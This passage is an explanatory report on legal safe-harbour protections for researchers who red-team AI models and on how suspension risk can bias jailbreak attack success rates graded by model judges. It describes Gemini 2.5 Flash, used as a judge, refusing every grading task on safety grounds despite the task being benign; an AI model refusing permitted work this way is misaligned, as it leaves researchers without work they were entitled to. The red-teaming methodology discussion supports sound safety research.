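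Three co-authors took the idea to US policymakers in June 2024 with the memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported in the policy brief mentioned in the previous section that none of the seven companies in the original review offered comprehensive protection.

A separate attempt to change the rules used copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs from generative AI. Opponents called the request premature and too broad.

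The US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption. It thought the law didn't cover most of the research, but that some prompts might count as bypassing a safeguard. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, however, concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. The Librarian agreed and refused the exemption in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 28 October.

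Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the research. The Librarian called on Congress to consider the issue. The decision covers three years, so the next chance for an exemption under this process comes in 2027.

The refusal probably changed little for people who grade answers. An ordinary judge prompt doesn't bypass any access control, and companies could still have closed accounts even under a broad exemption.

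The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the safe harbour proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the findings. The evaluators have to meet conditions, such as following the company's disclosure procedure. The promise covers only people a company has given access to evaluate its most capable models, not everyone with an API key. Like the original proposal, it doesn't clearly apply when the company's model is used only as the judge.

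In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies that adopt it commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised. According to CyberScoop, they also promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists model behaviour, unintended outputs and safety bypasses among the things researchers may test. Companies can choose whether to adopt it, and they can protect traditional security research without protecting AI research. Testers therefore have to check each provider's programme, and researchers who only want a model to grade content would still have to ask whether that counts as testing.

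### How the risk can change results

Researchers may change a test to avoid suspension, which can affect the attack success rate even if no account is ever suspended. These changes don't show up in coverage, because a judge can still grade every answer in the test after a researcher has removed the most dangerous requests.

Longpre et al. provide the most direct evidence that uncertainty about how companies will react affects what researchers test. In informal discussions with colleagues, they heard that researchers might choose more benign attacks over more dangerous ones, or text over more provocative images, for this reason. Some waited until others had done similar work without trouble. Longpre et al. also saw research concentrate on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without an account that could be suspended.

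The paper draws on discussions rather than a survey, and it gives no numbers. The discussions included only people who had decided to do safety research, so they excluded anyone the risk had deterred completely. Researchers could also study Llama 2 in ways that closed models didn't allow, which could explain much of its popularity. The discussions concerned testing in general, so applying them to grading is conjecture.

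Researchers who leave out a category of harm to protect their accounts can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. For example, suppose a test has eight categories with 50 requests in each, and the target model gives harmful help with 10 requests in each of seven categories and with 40 in biology. The attack success rate is 110/400, or 27.5%, but without biology it falls to 70/350, or 20%. If the model had refused every biology request, leaving them out would instead raise the rate from 17.5% to 20%.

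OpenAI's advice could have a similar effect. The company suggests that API developers use its moderation tool to find content that may break its policies. A grading team that followed this advice by removing flagged answers would remove many of the successful attacks. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the tool flags 150 of them and no harmless ones, the measured share of harmful answers falls from 20% to about 6% (50 of 850). The team could avoid this error by grading the flagged answers with a trained classifier on its own computers.

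Grading fewer answers sends less harmful text to the provider but increases the sampling error. With 100 answers and a 20% success rate, the error is about ±8 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish that attack from one that works 30% of the time. No study discussed here reports reducing its sample because of account rules, and cost is a more common reason for small tests.

One study had to change its judges because of a safety filter rather than a suspension. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, 2026) compared how strictly models moderate answers on their websites and through their APIs. The plan included Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third judge, but Gemini blocked every attempt on safety grounds, even though it only had to decide whether a response was more or less moderated. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed all the tasks, but two judges can't settle disagreements by majority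 vote.

A suspension partway through a run could do more damage. Suppose a program is set to grade 500 answers from attack A and then 500 from attack B, and the provider suspends the account after 600. The researcher has verdicts on all of A's answers but only 100 of B's. If a second judge grades the other 400, any difference in strictness between the judges will mainly affect the results for attack B.

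Grading the answers in random order would largely prevent this. The 400 answers without a verdict would then be a nearly random sample from both attacks, so dropping them would reduce precision but introduce little bias. Researchers have good reason to assume that verdicts are missing at random in few other situations.
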